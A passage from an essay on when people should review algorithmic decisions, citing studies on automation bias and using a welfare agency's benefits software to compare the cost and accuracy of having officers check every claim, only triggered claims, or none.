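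Green's proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on an agency that wants to introduce a new system. But unless the evidence favours an algorithm, the default is usually to let people decide alone, and the agency doesn't have to prove that they decide well. If officers working alone are wrong in 10% of cases, keeping them in charge while the agency gathers evidence also harms claimants. A fairer test would hold the existing process to the same standard. Approval by a council also doesn't give individual claimants anyone to question about their own case.

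### What people might add

Defenders of human decisions reply that accuracy is not the only aim. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want treatment from a language model. His argument appeals to patients' preferences, which might change if the model were clearly safer. A better argument is that when an organisation takes something from people, it owes them reasons and someone they can challenge. Green cites Danielle Citron's concern that automation often leaves people without notice of a decision or a meaningful way to contest it.

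This argument supports having a person decide appeals more than having a person decide every case. Only claimants who lose a payment have something to challenge. They need reasons and a named person with the power to restore the payment, but that person could become involved after the software's decision. However, if people review decisions only on appeal, the harm may come before the review, and most people may never appeal. Cigna expected that 95% of those it refused would not. If someone could lose their home because of a decision, a person should therefore make that decision before it takes effect.

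Another reply is that many decisions have no single right answer, so the experiments can't settle who should make them. The benefits agency, for example, can't use accuracy to decide whether to count arrears when the claimant earned them or when the money arrived. But that is a reason for a named official to choose the rule, because if each officer chose separately, claimants with identical wages would receive different answers.

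Discretion matters when the right choice depends on the person's own circumstances or values. For instance, a patient may prefer fewer side effects to a slightly better chance of survival. These cases do justify a human decision each time. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, objects that the JAMA essay gives too little weight to what physicians offer beyond diagnosis and choosing a treatment. The same cases may also justify hiding the AI's recommendation, because in experiments Green cites, risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to weigh risk more heavily relative to other considerations.

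The remaining argument for a human decision is that a person may catch rare failures. The evidence for this is mixed, because people catch some failures but are worst at catching convincing ones. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, most participants never noticed that the system had failed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, even with visual explanations. In Chanda and colleagues' study, some physicians started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the system's sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

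Human reviewers have a better chance of improving the outcome if they look where the system is likely to fail. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases, although the workshops didn't establish which approach caught more errors.

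*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists by the team of Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar. AI assistance did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar suggests a similar division of work for radiology, in which AI reads the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians read the rest. This should work well if the system's confidence is reliable, which it probably wasn't for the arrears payment.

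### Forty grave errors in 10,000 claims

A checkpoint can be worth having even if it lowers average accuracy. Suppose the welfare agency's software decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 300 wrong. Of these errors, 260 are ordinary, such as a small underpayment that the agency later corrects. The other 40 are grave. They all come from the software's mistake about arrears, and each could cause a claimant to lose their home.

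Suppose officers decide every claim and correct 80 of the ordinary errors and 30 of the grave ones, but also turn 250 correct recommendations into ordinary errors. Accuracy then falls from 97% to 95.6%. A trigger could instead send officers only the 800 claims with a sudden jump in earnings, which include 36 of the 40 grave errors. At the same rates, officers would prevent 27 grave errors and add a net 13 ordinary ones.

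The next table compares the total cost for three possible costs of a grave error, assuming an ordinary error costs £200 and a review costs £5.

| Design | Ordinary errors | Grave errors | Accuracy | Total if a grave error costs £2,000 | £5,000 | £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint | 260 | 40 | 97.0% | £132,000 | £252,000 | £2,052,000 |
| Every claim | 430 | 10 | 95.6% | £156,000 | £186,000 | £636,000 |
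| 800 triggered claims | 273 | 13 | 97.1% | £84,600 | £123,600 | £708,600 |

A checkpoint on every claim lowers accuracy, but it costs less than no checkpoint if a grave error costs more than £2,800. The trigger costs even less, unless a grave error costs more than £25,800. Above that, a checkpoint on every claim costs the least, because preventing three more grave errors than the trigger saves more than the extra reviews and ordinary errors cost.

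The trigger looks good because its designers correctly guessed where the grave errors would be. If the 800 claims included only 8 of the 40 grave errors, officers would prevent 6, and checking every claim would become the cheapest design once a grave error cost more than about £3,200. An agency with new software, whose faults nobody knows yet, therefore has a better case for checking every claim for a while, if it has enough officers.

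Checking a random sample of claims can help find the faults. A sample of 400 would have about an 80% chance of including at least one of the grave errors, and officers who catch three-quarters of such errors would have about a 70% chance of noticing at least one. The agency could then correct the software. Appeals would reveal the problem less reliably, since only two of the 40 affected claimants would appeal if the appeal rate were 5%.

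The agency can avoid putting a price on a lost home, which some people will object to, by asking what it would give up to prevent one. Moving from the trigger to a checkpoint on every claim prevents three grave errors but adds 157 ordinary errors and £46,000 in reviews, or about 52 ordinary errors and £15,000 for each home. Officers can't settle whether that is worth it while deciding individual claims, so a named official has to choose. Under Green's proposal, the public could challenge that choice and the evidence for it before the software decided its first claim.
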